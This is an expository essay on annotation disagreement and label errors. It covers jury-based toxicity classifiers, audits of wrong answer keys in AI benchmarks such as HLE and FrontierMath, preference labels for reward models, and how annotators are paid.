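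Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Reddit and the chat platform Discord to design juries. On average, the share of non-White jurors in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. The juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on divisive comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46% of the time on comments whose verdict changed, compared with 37% on other comments.

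The 13.6% can't all be attributed to the new juries, because the comparison changed the prediction model as well as the jurors. Two models will often differ on comments close to the cut-off, even if they represent the same people. Running the new model with a jury that matched the original dataset would have shown how many decisions changed because of the jurors.

The method also makes it easy to choose a bad jury. Gordon and colleagues warn that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and that a platform could use juries to avoid taking a position or accepting blame. The jurors' ratings are also only predictions of how real people would respond, and none of those people has read the comment. If a person always misses sarcasm, an accurate prediction of their rating will contain the same error.

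A jury adds nothing to a case like "entrenched", which any moderator can resolve by reading the rule. It is more useful for deciding what "hateful" should cover, or whose reading of "Whatever you say, boss" should prevail. The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. If replacing one juror would reverse it, the case is probably borderline, and the platform should hesitate to call either decision an error.

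## Wrong answers in benchmarks, and what to do with flagged items

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, usually don't allow for borderline cases. Each question has one answer in the answer key, and a model that gives a different answer loses a point. As models improve, faulty questions account for a growing share of the points they lose.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 30 of the recorded answers are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 97%. A model that scores 98% must have given the wrong recorded answer at least ten times, perhaps because it memorised the answer key or shares a misconception with the people who wrote it. Errors in the key matter much less for a weak model. One that gets 60% of the questions right scores about 58%, so the errors explain only about 2 of the 42 points it loses.

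Now suppose that another 50 of the questions have two defensible answers, and the key contains only one of them. A model that never gives an indefensible answer might match the key on half of these. Its score then depends on what the benchmark's maintainers do:

| Treatment of the 50 questions | Score with the 30 wrong keys left in | Score with the 30 keys corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one recorded answer | 94.5% | 97.5% |
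| Drop the questions | 96.8% | 100% |
| Accept both answers | 97.0% | 100% |

If the maintainers keep only one of the defensible answers to each of the 50 questions, luck affects the ranking too. With the wrong keys left in, a flawless model that matches the key on 40 of those questions scores 96%, while another flawless model that matches it on 10 scores 93%. Switching the key to the other defensible answer would only reverse their order.

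### Audits of nearly solved tests

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten popular test sets. They used confident learning to choose which labels crowdworkers would review, and found that errors in a test set can lead developers to choose the worse of two models.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tried to build "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score is possible. They took samples from fifteen nearly solved benchmarks and gave each question to several leading models. They then read every question where at least one model's answer didn't match the key. They corrected the key if it was the only problem, and removed the question if it was badly written.

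Excluding one benchmark about photographs, they found 26 wrong answer keys and 310 bad questions among 3,062. Some of the bad questions contradict themselves, such as a problem that begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. Others lack essential information, such as a question about a curve whose equations are missing. But 193 of the 310 came from three reading-comprehension tests, where the usual problem was that a question had more acceptable answers than anyone could list. Many of the removed questions were therefore probably hard cases rather than mistakes, although the published counts don't separate the two.

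The faulty questions caused 48% of the average model's apparent errors on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so about half were genuine. For example, one version of Claude correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. Developers who assumed that the last few per cent of errors were label noise would have overlooked such mistakes.

Models have improved since then. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The top five got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, although they averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that required consistent success across closely related questions. If a model answers 98% of a benchmark's questions correctly and 3% of the answer keys are wrong, the benchmark contains more mistakes than the model makes.

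Truong and colleagues looked for questions that strong models fail more often than weak ones. They distinguished between ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and faults in the automatic grading. In the benchmark where their method worked best, experts found flaws in 42 of the 50 questions it flagged. This 84% rate applies only to the flagged questions, so it doesn't show how common errors are in the whole benchmark.

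Their examples show that different categories of error need different fixes. One medical answer key has blood lactate falling during intense exercise, which contradicts basic physiology. Other medical questions are about the "second most common" cause of something, which varies by place and year. Correcting the key fixes the first kind of question, but the second kind needs a place and a date.

Grading faults can be more common than wrong keys or ambiguous questions. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 GSM8K questions, and people checked the results. About 30 questions were invalid. Roughly 28 had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. In one case the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Counting every mismatch with the key as a wrong label would have attributed the grader's mistakes to the question writers.

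### Humanity's Last Exam

Harder benchmarks have more errors, because fewer people can check the answers. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains 2,500 questions from many academic fields. According to Scale Labs, nearly 1,000 experts competed for prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. A contest for hard questions may draw in questions with wrong answer keys, because these look very hard when competent models answer correctly and are marked wrong.

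Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole set in *HLE-Verified* after independent reviewers had reported ambiguous questions and wrong answers. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. The team's experts then decided which questions to keep unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, and the team's experts settled the final version. The team kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and labelled 689 uncertain.

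Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so not all of them corrected a wrong answer. The models' results give a rough idea of how many did affect scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 10 points on the full text-only set. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the set. Most other models' figures imply almost the same share.

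The corrected questions also look suspiciously easy for some models. GPT-5.2 got 52% of them right but, by the same arithmetic, only about 40% of the others. For Grok 4.1 the figures are 43% and 24%, while Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both. One possible reason is that the other questions include the uncertain ones, many of which may still have wrong keys. Another is that the experts were given the models' answers as evidence and leaned towards them. Having some experts solve the questions without seeing the key or the models' answers would help distinguish these explanations.

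Zhai and colleagues separate kinds of fault more finely than most auditors, distinguishing, for example, an incorrect answer from an ambiguous question and from a formatting error that changes the meaning. In each of the five subjects they revised, about 70% or more of the faults in answers were plainly incorrect answers. But they revised only subjects in which experts can check answers reliably, such as mathematics and chemistry. In other subjects, they mostly labelled doubtful questions "uncertain", a group that mixes questions on which experts disagree with questions that nobody on the team knew enough to judge.

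Even some of the "incorrect" answers are debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question is what share of the proposals the target should accept if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 1, because different computations on the chips give slightly different results. The revised answer is exactly 1, which follows from the theory. Zhai and colleagues treat the original as a confusion between theory and engineering. But someone who ran the test might well see a rate just below 1, so unless the question specified the theoretical rate, it seems to have two defensible answers.

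Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, now uses a refined set called HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original HLE as a legacy test. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, because a higher score on the smaller set could come from more accurate answer keys, fewer contested questions or easier material. A language model still decides whether each answer matches the key, so grading errors remain possible.

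### FrontierMath

Benchmarks can contain many faulty questions even in mathematics, where one might expect few contested answers. FrontierMath consists of difficult problems written and vetted by mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but planned a full human review before changing any scores.

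The new version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes corrections to 135 problems and the removal of 12 more, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in the hardest tier, compared with 5 of 128 in the easier tiers. Perhaps the hardest problems were also the hardest to repair. The published counts combine wrong answers with badly stated problems, so the 42% is not a rate of wrong answers.

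A fault in a published problem can go unnoticed. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that the benchmark's first public example contained a nonsensical formula. The problem's author confirmed the mistake, and apparently nobody had reported it before. A good mathematician, or a good model, might guess what the author meant and still give the recorded answer. An audit that looks only at failed questions would then miss the fault.

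### When models choose what to check

Auditing only the questions that a model fails also favours that model. In the example with 1,000 questions, a flawless model appears to fail 55: the 30 with wrong keys, and 25 of the 50 with two defensible answers. If reviewers inspect only these 55, correct the 30 keys and drop the 25 ambiguous questions, the model scores 100% on the remaining 975.

But the benchmark still contains 25 ambiguous questions, all with keys that match this model's interpretation. A second flawless model that chooses between interpretations at random would match about half of those keys and score 98.7%, so the audit has created a difference between two equally good models.

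Vendrow and colleagues reduce this bias by inspecting a question if any of several models fails it. If five models chose independently between two equally likely interpretations, they would all match the key on about one ambiguous question in 32, and those questions would not be inspected. In practice, models often share an interpretation, so more would be missed. They acknowledge that their counts are lower bounds for this reason.

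Zhai and colleagues avoid this problem because experts screened every question. Epoch AI ultimately found more faulty problems than its AI-assisted review had flagged, which suggests that limiting the work to the early flags would have missed some.

### Preferences between two answers

Developers also train language models on people's preferences. An annotator sees two responses to the same request and chooses the better one. A common approach is to train a second model, called a reward model, to give each response a score r. The difference between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one response to the other:

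P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Some recorded preferences are mistakes, while others reflect lasting differences between people. Harvey and colleagues note that agreement is not necessarily a meaningful measure of quality when annotators are asked for their preferences. Filtering by agreement can therefore do more harm to preference data than to data from tasks with right answers.

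Five people label each of two invented pairs of responses. Everyone prefers A in the first pair, but each person clicks the wrong button 5% of the time. In the second pair, 60% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B, and nobody clicks the wrong button.

| | Clear pair with slips | Divided pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one of the five labels differs | 23% | 91% |
| Chance that the majority chooses A | 99.9% | 68% |
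| Difference in scores that fits the expected labels | 2.9 | 0.4 |

If a team keeps only unanimous pairs, it loses less than a quarter of pairs like the first and nearly all of those like the second, so the reward model learns little about requests on which people differ. Taking the majority label corrects almost every slip, but it also turns a 60–40 division into a unanimous preference, and about a third of the time that preference is for B. The reward model then cannot tell a narrow preference from an overwhelming one.

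Leaving the slips in does less damage in this example. They make the preference for A in the clear pair look weaker than it is, but A still gets the higher score. This would change if slips were much more common or if people tended to make the same mistake. For instance, if four annotators chose a false answer because it was fluent and sounded confident, and the fifth noticed the error, filtering by agreement would remove the only careful label.

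The four annotators were wrong if they were asked which answer is more accurate, but if they were asked which one they liked better, all five labels may be sincere. Instructions to choose the "better" response don't specify which of these is meant.

Even if the 60–40 split is kept, a single score can't show who prefers which response, so a developer who wants to serve both groups needs to know which annotator gave each label. Showing annotators an AI model's choice first could also hide real disagreement among them. Harvey and colleagues cite evidence that people working with language models sometimes adopt labels they would not have chosen on their own.

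### Matching the remedy to the problem

Harvey and colleagues argue that a team should find out why a label is bad before trying to fix it. The last column of this table applies their advice to a benchmark already in use.

| Source of the problem | Remedies from Harvey and colleagues | Possible remedy in a finished benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Retrain annotators, give them feedback or filter them | Correct the key |
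| Ambiguity | Improve the instructions or refine the labels | Reword the question |
| Impossibility | Re-process or filter the data | Restore the missing information or remove the question |
| Subjectivity | Improve the instructions or refine the labels | Accept several answers or keep the distribution |
| Identity | Filter annotators | Collect answers from the intended group |

Their remedy for subjectivity works best when annotators are all meant to apply one standard. In a survey of opinions, more detailed instructions could remove the differences the researchers want to measure. Harvey and colleagues also suggest letting annotators mark an item as impossible to label, which helps separate missing information from unclear instructions.

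Correcting the answer key is the best remedy when evidence or a calculation can settle the answer, but corrections can be wrong too. Vendrow and colleagues compared their work with another team's corrections to 100 of the same mathematics questions. The teams differed on one question, where the other team's expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Removing a question avoids having to choose an answer, but it can greatly shrink a benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues removed 352 of 600 questions about photographs, including one that asked whether a baby was wearing socks when the picture didn't make that clear. Removing unclear questions also changes what the benchmark measures, because people often ask them and a test without any can't show whether a model detects them.

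Rewriting the instructions can prevent errors that a later vote would not fix. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), annotators' average accuracy on images was 76% with clear rules and 60% with vaguer standards. The difference was much smaller for images that showed no barriers. Vaguer standards do, however, leave room for annotators' own expertise. Applying new instructions to a finished dataset also means paying for new labels.

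Accepting several answers is fairer to models when the valid answers form a short list, but it also makes random guesses more likely to be right. On an inference question with three possible labels, accepting two labels instead of one raises the chance of guessing correctly from 33% to 67%. Maintainers should therefore accept a second answer only if someone can defend it, even when some annotators chose it.

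Keeping the whole distribution of labels preserves the most information. Gruber and colleagues cite research in which image classifiers trained on distributions of human labels performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images. They also distinguish a label that consists of probabilities from one that also records how uncertain those probabilities are. Three votes out of five and 60 out of 100 are both 60%. But if every share was equally plausible beforehand, the true share has a 95% chance of being between about 22% and 88% after five votes, and between about 50% and 69% after 100.

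Narrowing that range is expensive, and the distribution will still include any slips. Many uses also require one answer. Three of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but they still needed a single gold label for each. They could have published the individual votes beside it, which takes almost no extra work once a team has collected them.

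### Who pays for disagreement

Annotators can lose their wages when managers mistake hard cases for errors. This happened in a study by Zhang and colleagues, where managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay. Harvey and colleagues call this an objectionable labour practice.

Paying only for labels that match the majority of five can be unfair, because it penalises annotators most heavily on the items where disagreement is most legitimate. On pairs like the divided one, about 30% of labels would go unpaid, although nobody had made a mistake. On the clear pair, about 5% would go unpaid, and all of those labels would be slips.

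Annotators can also lose money because of faulty data. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) reproduces instructions for a task based on laser scans, in which the points that represent stationary objects sometimes drift. The client couldn't use such scans. Under the instructions, annotators had to cancel them and would not be paid for labelling them, so they had to inspect each scan for faults before starting. Paying a small fee for every correctly reported fault would give annotators a reason to look for bad data.

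Unpaid work was common in earlier crowdwork. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) cites a 2015 study in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or had not been paid for it. For every hour of paid work, workers also spent 18 minutes on unpaid tasks such as searching for jobs.

The threat of losing pay also affects the labels. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes how it pushes workers to suppress their own interpretation and guess what the client wants. Agreement then rises partly because workers have stopped reporting what they see. Nobody recorded the missing disagreement, so a later analyst can't recover it with a statistical model or an error detector.

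A bonus for accuracy still makes sense when someone can check the answer independently. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* found that financial incentives improved accuracy in a task with known answers. When the only check is agreement with other annotators, the same bonus rewards conformity.
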